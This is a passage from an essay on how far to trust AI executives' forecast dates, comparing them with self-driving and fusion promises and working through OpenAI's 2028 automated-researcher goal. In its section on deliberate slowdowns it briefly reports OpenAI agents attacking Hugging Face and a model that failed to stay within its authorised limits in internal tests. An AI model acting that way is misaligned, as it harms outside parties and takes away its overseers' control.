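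Altman had already come close to declaring success in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the year had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". Coding agents arguably fit that description, and Newport agrees that they had become impressive, but doing cognitive work is a much easier milestone than changing what companies produce. Altman wrote in the same essay that robots able to do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called this a bold prediction if one ignores the "may" and the undefined terms.

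Excluding hedged claims removes successes as well as failures. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said Anthropic's models "may actually hit" a higher danger level that year, meaning an unskilled person could use them to help make biological or chemical weapons. About ten weeks later, Anthropic applied the safeguards for that level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached it. Amodei also said AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. By then some engineers had stopped writing code, but Anthropic as a whole hadn't.

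Cherny's boldest claim, reported by Munis (2026) in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*, is that the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026. It would be very surprising if the title disappeared in the few weeks left, but here too he said only "could", so its survival wouldn't strictly prove him wrong.

### Executives who expected faster progress

Few AI executives have said that progress disappointed them. Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that it had been slower than he expected. An admission like that is useful because it does nothing to help a company raise money, although he may have been thinking partly of Meta's own difficulties. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company and so had less at stake than a serving executive, spoke of "overpredictions" in the industry and suggested that this would be the decade of the agent rather than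 the year.

Amodei told Patel that AI's abilities had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That would be excellent accuracy for a ten-year forecast. But he also said AI would be able to do software engineering from start to finish in one or two years, and the same error could double that wait.

Altman says AI has advanced faster than he expected. In July 2026 he told a podcast that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without expecting to see it themselves, according to Fortune (2026). He said "We are now, like, in the singularity", but gave no test that would let anyone check the claim.

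### Skills, workplaces and general intelligence

Sorting the thirteen scored claims by what they promised gives this:

| Kind of claim | On time | Weaker form on time | Late or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular skill | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Use at work, or revenue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finishing a particular product or trial | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| General intelligence | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The skill claims are Altman's from 2021 and June 2025, Murati's, OpenAI's about an intern, Zuckerberg's and Suleyman's. The median stretch factor for all thirteen predictions is 0.9 if the weaker forms count and above 1 if they don't. Both are well below the median of at least 2.0 for Musk's self-driving rivals, but the AI predictions are much more recent. A promise made in January 2025 for the end of that year can't have a factor much above 2 yet, however badly it turns out.

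Predictions about AI's skills did best, perhaps because they need only one success, like a self-driving demonstration, while changing a workplace also requires people to reorganise around the technology. Amodei described to Patel the steps between the two. AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next it does 90% of everything software engineers now do, including testing and writing memos, and then all of that. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only after those steps, and he called the first and last steps "worlds apart". Many people had taken his 2025 prediction to be about jobs. The revenue prediction is an exception to the pattern, because OpenAI's customers started paying much sooner than the company expected.

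The sample is far too small to prove any of this. If skill claims and general-intelligence claims were equally likely to succeed, both general-intelligence claims would still go unmet by chance about one time in five. The skill claims also had friendlier judges, since OpenAI measured o1 and the intern, and Anthropic ran the experiment that supports Altman's "novel insights" claim.

More seriously, both general-intelligence claims are Musk's, so we can't use the table to separate the difficulty of the subject from the optimism of the speaker. He made the March 2024 claim in a post on X, quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*. The next month he gave two dates in one interview. Fortune (2024) reported his date as the end of 2025, while HeraldLIVE (2024) quoted him saying "probably next year, within two years", which gave him until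 April 2026. According to Quartz, Gary Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that the prediction wouldn't come true by the end of 2025 and complained that Musk hadn't defined "smarter".

Musk in effect conceded the miss at Davos in January 2026, when he predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest, as NDTV reported. His longer forecast fails the remaining-time test, as his dates for self-driving cars did, because the milestone has stayed about five years away. In July 2020 he said AI vastly smarter than humans was less than five years away. In April 2024 he said AI smarter than all of humanity was five years away, and in January 2026 he said of the same milestone, "call it 5 years from now".

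Other executives' predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are only starting to arrive. Altman's date of the end of 2026 is weeks away. In an earlier interview he said AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term" (VentureBeat, 2025), which ends in January 2029.

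## How AGI differs from self-driving cars and fusion as something to forecast

The missed dates for self-driving cars and fusion are a guide to AGI timelines only if forecasting AGI is a similar problem. People who doubt that usually point to five differences, most of which would make AGI arrive sooner.

### AI is useful before it is finished

A self-driving car that needs rescuing once a week still needs a driver, so it costs more to run than an ordinary taxi. In May 2018, as Lee recounts, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet, but the minivans couldn't replace taxis profitably while they still needed drivers. A reactor that almost produces net electricity has nothing to sell. But people will pay for a program that writes a good first draft four times out of five, and that revenue can help pay for the next program. This should bring AGI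 closer, though perhaps not by much, because investors still fund most of what AI companies spend (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

The best reply is that AGI would have to work without supervision, and unsupervised work needs rare failure, as driving does. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has data on this. It gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values:

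| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by less than half.

Both horizons come from one fitted curve, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out:

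horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Opus 4.6's two figures imply a β of about 0.6, and extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and the curve fits short tasks badly. The 20 seconds is only an illustration, but anyone who wanted to leave the model alone with a day's work would need to know the real 99% horizon.

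Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks self-driving cars took so long because it is hard to make them reliable. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalls a perfect ride in an early Waymo around 2014, which made him think the technology was very close. He now describes the work as a "march of nines", in which the first nine is working 90% of the time, the second is 99%, and each further nine takes as much work as the one before. His team got through two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

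METR's curve implies a surprisingly similar pace for AI. Each extra nine of reliability shortens the time horizon about 48-fold. Recovering that takes between five and six doublings, or about 22 months at one doubling every four months. The match is probably partly luck, but it gives no sign that reliability will be much easier to achieve in AI than it was in driving.

People disagree about how many jobs need that many nines of reliability. Christiano argued in 2023 that driving is unusual because drivers make a long series of snap judgements they can't check, while software engineers can test their work and think it over. Karpathy replied that a mistake in important software can leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that if a person makes a certain mistake once in seven years, an AI writing code nonstop would make it much sooner. The answer depends mainly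 on whether a person or an automatic test can catch an error before it does harm. Where errors can be caught in time, AI may take over the work with far fewer nines than a self-driving taxi needs.

### AI progress has been measured

Unlike the founders of AI, today's executives have trend lines to forecast from. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and the research institute Epoch AI, which produces it, found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

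Going from 12-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, each about a year of work for one person, takes between seven and eight doublings. If METR's trend continues at four months per doubling, a model would succeed at half of such tasks in the second half of 2028 and at 80% of them about a year later.

Fusion had a similar trend in its triple product, which rose for about thirty years and then stalled when no new machines came into operation. AI's trend also depends on a growing supply of expensive equipment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 1,000 to 3,000. ITER stalled partly because it cost more than any one country would pay, and AI companies could reach a similar limit.

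Measurements of AI are also becoming less reliable as the models improve. METR's older suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts the estimate from 12 hours to just over seven. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks.

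Equal steps on METR's chart aren't equally difficult, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models went through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years was less impressive than it looks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so Fithian's result isn't itself a reason to expect a slowdown.

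The more serious doubt is whether the trend leads to AGI. METR built most of its tasks so that a computer could check the answers, and AI companies can train models much more easily on such problems. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows much shorter horizons on real work. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

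So the trends are good evidence that AI will keep improving at work a computer can check, at least for a year or two. They are much weaker evidence about judgement, which every common definition of AGI includes.

### AI may speed up its own research

AI can already do part of the research that improves it, unlike self-driving cars and fusion reactors. Progress in AI could therefore accelerate, and if it does, AGI would arrive sooner than forecasts based on past trends.

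The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. Its researchers examined internal data, including results from unreleased models, from mid-August to late October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

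Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The study also relied on an index of tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. But in *AI R&amp;D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to be wishful thinking. He says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

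But faster progress isn't the same as progress that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues asked what it would take for AI to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The algorithms behind AI have become about three times more efficient each year, while the research effort behind them also roughly tripled. So each doubling of efficiency seems to need a doubling of effort.
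2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores 4.5 points higher makes research about twice as productive, which they put at roughly 15% per point.

Their estimate of the actual gain is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Assuming no gain at the start,

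4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 extra points would raise research productivity by only about half, so each round of improvement would take longer than the last unless the company kept adding people and chips. The staff were probably overestimating, which would make the true figure lower still.

Cunningham and colleagues find this reassuring, but they don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and they think the gain has been growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Their 15% threshold is also rough, because it uses an estimate of algorithmic progress from 2024. Still, their calculation and METR's study are compatible, since AI can double a company's pace while the company also keeps growing. (They aren't entirely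 independent, as Cunningham works at METR.)

The loop may also improve some skills much more than others. AI could get very good at problems with a score to maximise and still be poor at choosing which problems are worth solving. AGI would then arrive much sooner for an executive who defines it by test results, but perhaps not for Hassabis, who wants a system able to devise new physics.

### Software needs less building

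A car company has to build another car for every extra robotaxi, but an AI company can run another copy of its model on chips it already has. Patel put this to Karpathy, who agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". If so, AI should spread faster than self-driving cars, and AI companies can test ideas in days, while a fusion company needs years.

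The reply is that the models need chips and power, and governments can stop both. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled over local opposition in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* gave separate odds to each obstacle in 2023, assuming in each case that the earlier steps had succeeded:

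| What has to happen by 2043 | Odds |
|---|---|
| AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Industry massively expands chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |

Multiplying these four probabilities gives about 3%, without counting the difficulty of inventing AGI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. The paper's milestone is also unusually demanding, since AI must do nearly all human work at human cost or less.

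How much physical construction matters therefore depends on the milestone. A company could have one very expensive system that matches people across most mental work without any new robots and with a fraction of the chips needed for widespread use. A ministry worried about jobs cares about the cheap, widespread version, which depends heavily on new power stations.

### Nobody has agreed on the finish line

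Anyone can check whether a taxi has a driver, and a meter can show whether a fusion plant is supplying electricity. No comparable check exists for AGI, so a builder can declare a date met, as Altman could this month, without having developed the technology any faster.

Companies could also redefine the goals for self-driving cars and fusion, though less easily than for AGI. Helion replaced "net electricity" with an easier goal, and Tesla sold a product called "Full Self-Driving" that needed a driver, but critics could point to the driver. With AGI, sceptics can change the definition too, by treating each new ability as not really intelligence. Without an agreed definition, it is harder to show either that a predicted date was met or that it was missed, although the builder is usually the first to say whether it was.

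### Christiano's bet

Christiano's lost bet on self-driving cars suggests another difference. In April 2016 he gave a 60% chance to driverless ride-hailing in ten American cities by July 2023. In an essay looking back on the bet, he wrote that 30–40% would have been sensible, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. In the same essay he gave a 30% chance to transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.

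He gave the two technologies similar odds, but the people he knew in self-driving thought even 30% by 2023 was too high, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% by 2033 was too low. If insiders' private confidence is informative, it supports a shorter timeline for AGI than for self-driving.

Christiano's evidence is honest and useful, but it is one man's impression of the people he knew. Optimists are more likely to become AGI researchers, and he chose which of them to respect. Uber's internal plan for 75,000 self-driving cars by 2019 also suggests that some self-driving insiders were far more confident than the three he met. He admitted that he had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying self-driving, compared with thousands on AI.

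After losing, he also guessed in 2023 that people would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the country's 50 largest cities in about two and a half years, or early 2026. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 cities by November, so his date was probably too early by less than a year.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell thinks forecasting AI is more like forecasting self-driving cars than AI's builders believe, because the same mistakes about intelligence affect both. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* describes four of these mistakes.

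One mistake is to treat narrow progress as progress towards general intelligence. People hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as first steps towards it. The objection that such systems are narrow has weakened since 2021, because one model can now write code, explain a contract and solve competition mathematics. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that the objection still has some force.

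Forecasts can go wrong by assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that if a person could do a mental task in under a second, AI could probably automate it now or soon. Much of driving consists of such tasks. If AGI has to include everything people do without thinking, the last few of those abilities could take longer to develop than all the more impressive ones.

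Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that researchers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the programs understood. Mitchell makes a similar point about tests, since a model that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may only have learned shortcuts. OpenAI's term "automated research intern" can lead to the same mistake, because readers will imagine a system that does everything a human intern does.

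Mitchell disputes the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain, citing research suggesting that people's abstract ideas depend on having a body. Of the four objections, this one has held up worst, given how much models now do without bodies. It still matters for a definition of AGI like Hassabis's, which includes physical skill.

All four are reasons to expect AGI dates to be too early, but estimating how early requires other evidence.

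### When companies slow down on purpose

In 2026 some AI companies delayed their own work because they were worried about it. Worry is a different cause of lateness from difficulty, the planning fallacy or promotion.

OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it announced a much wider pause, covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic, whose head had called in September for a slower pace, then postponed its next big training run to January.

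These delays are short compared with the forecasts they affect. Adding six weeks to a two-year forecast lengthens it by about 6%. They also affect different milestones. Altman claims that OpenAI will *have* a system he considers AGI, so shelving a public release doesn't make him late. If one company stops while its rivals continue, the date for the whole field may hardly move.

Longer delays could come from governments, and they become more likely as AI gets more capable. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* gave a 30% chance that regulation would derail AGI and a 10% chance that AI itself would cause a delay, for example if an expensive early AGI warned people to slow down. Together these give a 37% chance of at least one. Those guesses are three years old and hard to test, but the reasoning is sound, because people would be most tempted to stop AI if it advanced as fast as the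 executives with the shortest timelines predict.

A forecast that misses its date because of a pause should still count as late, unless the speaker made it conditional on there being no pause. But such a miss is weaker evidence about how well the speaker judged the technology. Amodei's own forecast, for example, could fail because he persuades the industry to slow down.

### Which differences have the best evidence

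These differences are ranked by strength of evidence, strongest first, not by how much each would matter.

| Difference | Effect on the date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed finish line | Earlier announcements | Strong: the definitions conflict openly |
| Useful before complete | Earlier for supervised work, little change for unsupervised | Strong that people pay for it, moderate on reliability |
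| Companies pause on purpose | Later | Strong that it happens, but only for weeks or months so far |
| AI speeds up its own research | Earlier, perhaps by years | Moderate: one company, heavily redacted |
| Less building | Earlier in the laboratory, less so for wide use | Moderate, and it depends on the milestone |
| Measured trends | Earlier for skills a computer can check | Strong trend, but fusion had one too |
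| Insiders are more confident | Earlier | Weak: personal impressions |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. The trends are the best-measured item in the table, but they rank low because they barely distinguish AI from fusion. Self-improvement ranks higher because neither cars nor reactors had anything like it. It could also throw off a forecast based on their records more than any other item. If the gain per point on Epoch's index rose from about 9% to well above 15%, the old stretch factors would be a poor guide to AGI, which could arrive much sooner than they suggest.

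## Adjusting an AI executive's date, with a worked example

A reader who doubts an executive's date can still use it by turning it into a range of dates, based on how long other builders took to keep their promises. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good example because it is specific to the month and the company publishes figures on its progress.

### The procedure

1. Write down the milestone and the date on which the speaker announced it.
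2. Decide whether the speaker is giving a plan for their own product or a forecast for the whole field. A field-wide forecast usually needs a smaller correction, because only one company has to succeed.
3. Choose at least two reference classes, since no single one is likely to fit an AI claim well.
4. Find a quick, a typical and a slow stretch factor for each class.
5. Weight each class by how closely it resembles the claim, before working out any dates. Someone who sees the dates first will be tempted to pick the weights that give the answer they wanted.
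6. Cross out every outcome that would have happened by now, and share its chance among the others.
7. Report the median with a range around it.

### What OpenAI said it would build

OpenAI announced the researcher in late October 2025, on the same livestream as its research intern. The end of March 2028 was then 29 months away.

The milestone is harder to define because OpenAI's leaders have described it in several ways. On the livestream, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki promised a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent research projects, according to The Decoder. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that when someone asked when AGI would arrive, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead gave March 2028 as the goal for "a true automated AI researcher". The following spring, Pachocki talked of "a whole research lab in a data center", according to a summary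 of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

By June the wording was much softer. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside the company's staff. In September OpenAI described a researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Such a system could still work independently, as a doctoral student with a supervisor can. Fortune (2026) still understood the 2028 system to be one that could set its own research questions.

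OpenAI's date passes the remaining-time test. It was 29 months away in October 2025 and about 19 months away in September 2026, so the wait shrank about as fast as time passed. But Helion also kept a date while making its milestone easier, and automating "a significant fraction" of research is far easier than building a fully autonomous researcher.

This example uses a stricter version of the milestone, closer to what Pachocki first described. The system must choose its own research questions, within a field people have set, and carry a project of several months through to a useful result without anyone rescuing it. OpenAI graded its own intern, so an outside evaluator should confirm this milestone. The claim is a plan for OpenAI's own product, so the small correction for field-wide forecasts doesn't apply.

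### Four records to compare it with

| Record | Quick | Typical | Slow | Arrival at the typical factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' claims about the next few years | 0.3 | 1 | 2.5 | March 2028 | 30% |
| First-of-a-kind engineering, such as NASA's | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | Early 2029 | 20% |
| Musk's self-driving rivals | 1.6 | 2 | 3.8 | August 2030 | 30% |
| Unsolved problems: early AI, fusion, Musk in 2015 | 3.9 | 5 | 7 | November 2037 | 20% |

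The typical outcome gets half of each record's weight, and the quick and slow ones get a quarter each.

Most of these factors come from claims already scored. Three of the thirteen AI claims took between 0.2 and 0.4 of the time allowed, so the quick factor is 0.3. The median was 0.9, rounded up to 1 because some of the successes were partial. The engineering factor of 1.4 is the Orion capsule's, which is somewhat worse than the medians of 1.0 to 1.2 for roads, buildings and software. The median for Musk's rivals is at least 2.0, so a factor of 2 is generous to OpenAI, although those seven claims are famous partly because they failed. The factor of 5 comes from Musk's 2015 claim. It is a rough middle for a group in which chess took 3.9 times as long as predicted and several promises are still open.

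The weights are a judgement, and another reader could defend different ones. OpenAI's goal comes from the same industry as the AI claims and allows a similar amount of time, but most of those claims were about a single skill. Self-driving companies had to make a machine do a whole job with nobody standing by, which the strict milestone also requires. NASA gets less weight because it commits to dates only after developing the technology. The unsolved problems also get 20%, because nobody knows whether choosing good research questions needs an idea that AI companies don't have yet.

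By early December 2026, 13 of the 29 months had gone, so the stretch factor is already above 0.45. The quick outcome in the first row would have arrived in July 2026, and it didn't. Crossing it out removes 7.5 points and leaves 92.5, so the median is the date at which the running total passes 46.25:

| Stretch factor | Arrival | Points so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2028 | 20 |
| 1.4 | Early 2029 | 30 |
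| 1.6 | September 2029 | 37.5 |
| 2 | August 2030 | 52.5 |
| 2.2 | February 2031 | 57.5 |
| 2.5 | November 2031 | 65 |
| 3.8 | December 2034 | 72.5 |
| 3.9 | March 2035 | 77.5 |
| 5 | November 2037 | 87.5 |
| 7 | September 2042 | 92.5 |

The median is August 2030. OpenAI has about a 22% chance (20 out of 92.5) of meeting its date and about a one in six chance of still not having the researcher by March 2035.

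If March 2028 passes with no researcher, a reader can remove another 20 percentage points and recalculate the median. The new median is February 2031, only six months later than before, because a missed deadline was already the likely result in the calculation.

### How far the weights move the answer

| AI claims | Engineering | Self-driving | Unsolved problems | Chance by March 2028 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
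| 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 41% | Early 2029 |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 0% | 34% | September 2029 |
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 22% | August 2030 |
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 8% | August 2030 |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 8% | March 2035 |

The median ranges over six years. Because there are so few possible outcomes, small changes don't move it, but larger ones make it jump. For example, moving ten points from the unsolved problems to the AI claims leaves it at August 2030, while moving twenty makes it almost a year earlier.

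None of these weightings makes March 2028 more likely than not. A reader would get above 50% only by relying almost entirely on the AI companies' own record, which would be reasonable for the June wording. For Pachocki's original wording, the last row is defensible. So the choice of milestone can affect the estimate more than a reader's view of OpenAI's honesty.

### What OpenAI's progress figures add

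In November OpenAI reported that its agents finished 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. In odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, that is a rise from 0.15 to 0.54, or 3.6-fold in seven months. To reach 90%, the odds have to rise to 9:

months needed = 7 × ln(9 ÷ 0.54) ÷ ln(3.6) ≈ 15

That would be about January 2028, two months before the deadline, for tasks that fit inside one working day. But a project in the strict milestone takes months. The date also comes from a line through only two points, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

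The results also vary by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. The ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a person. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had worked out some of the central ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, according to Infobae.

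There are also signs of faster progress, though estimates of the speed-up vary. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, only about a sixth faster than Epoch's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024.

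This evidence could justify moving perhaps ten or twenty points of weight to the AI claims, but it isn't strong enough to replace the other records, because nearly all of it concerns well-defined tasks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

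### Common mistakes

Before correcting a date, a reader should find out whether someone else already has. Suppose an adviser has doubled the wait for OpenAI's date, moving it to August 2030. If a minister who knows that builders run late then doubles the wait again, she will plan for June 2035.

Readers can make the same mistake in the other direction. Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI doing AI research would set the pace of progress "within the next few years", so their date probably assumes some speed-up already. Bringing the date forward because METR found a speed-up at Anthropic may count the speed-up twice. An earlier date would be justified if the speed-up was bigger than OpenAI expected. It did surprise outsiders such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi.

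Using a factor from a different kind of milestone can produce absurd dates. Anthropic employees using its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Dividing OpenAI's remaining 16 months by 12 would put the researcher's arrival in mid-January 2027. But METR estimated the speedup in the improvement of Anthropic's models at 1.9 times, which is much closer to what a date depends on. The 0.9 factor for OpenAI's intern also seems close, but the researcher, unlike an intern, who follows instructions, has to decide what to work on.

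The intern is also only one result from one company. A reader who used it as the whole reference class would conclude that OpenAI meets its dates, just as a reader who used only Musk's 37 self-driving claims would conclude that builders almost never do.

People also read goals as forecasts. The Information called the 2028 date part of Pachocki's "very specific prediction", but Altman had called it a goal. Organisations often set goals they expect to miss, as NASA did when it aimed for 1967 and privately put the odds at even or worse. OpenAI hasn't published its odds for March 2028. If it thinks they are one in four, its estimate is close to the 22% above, and missing the date would be little evidence about its judgement.

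Finally, in none of the four records did a builder stop because the product was becoming dangerous. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and Altman said in November that treating the next four years like the last four "would be very bad", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Some people want to slow automated research in particular. In a statement reproduced by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, signatories including OpenAI's chief scientist ask the American government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

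A pause on one model may cause less delay than it seems. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra in August, the computing it gave to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing went to other models. The chance of a long pause is clearest when stated separately, because a one in four chance of a one-year stop adds three months on average, but a planner needs to know that the delay could last the full year.

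### When to leave a date alone, and when to ignore it

A date needs no adjustment if the method already works, the milestone is precise and the speaker has met several similar dates, because the typical factor is then about 1. A speaker who gives odds, as NASA's administrator did for the Moon landing, has already accounted for much of the uncertainty, so a reader should check the odds instead of moving the date later.

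The June version of OpenAI's goal is close to this. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the company's list prices, and 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, according to Infobae. AI could well be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and on a loose reading it already is. Moving that date to 2030 would be a mistake, even though nobody can score the goal as met or missed when it only says "may".

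At the other extreme, an executive's statement should barely count when it names no event, when the speaker alone decides whether it came true, or when the predicted wait has stayed the same for years. On 1 December 2026 Altman told an Amazon conference, where Amazon and OpenAI expanded their partnership, that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). His statement gives no date to adjust and no way to test it. A ministry would do better to plan from measured trends and from forecasts by people who don't sell the product, and to treat what Altman said only as a sign that OpenAI expects to release another model.
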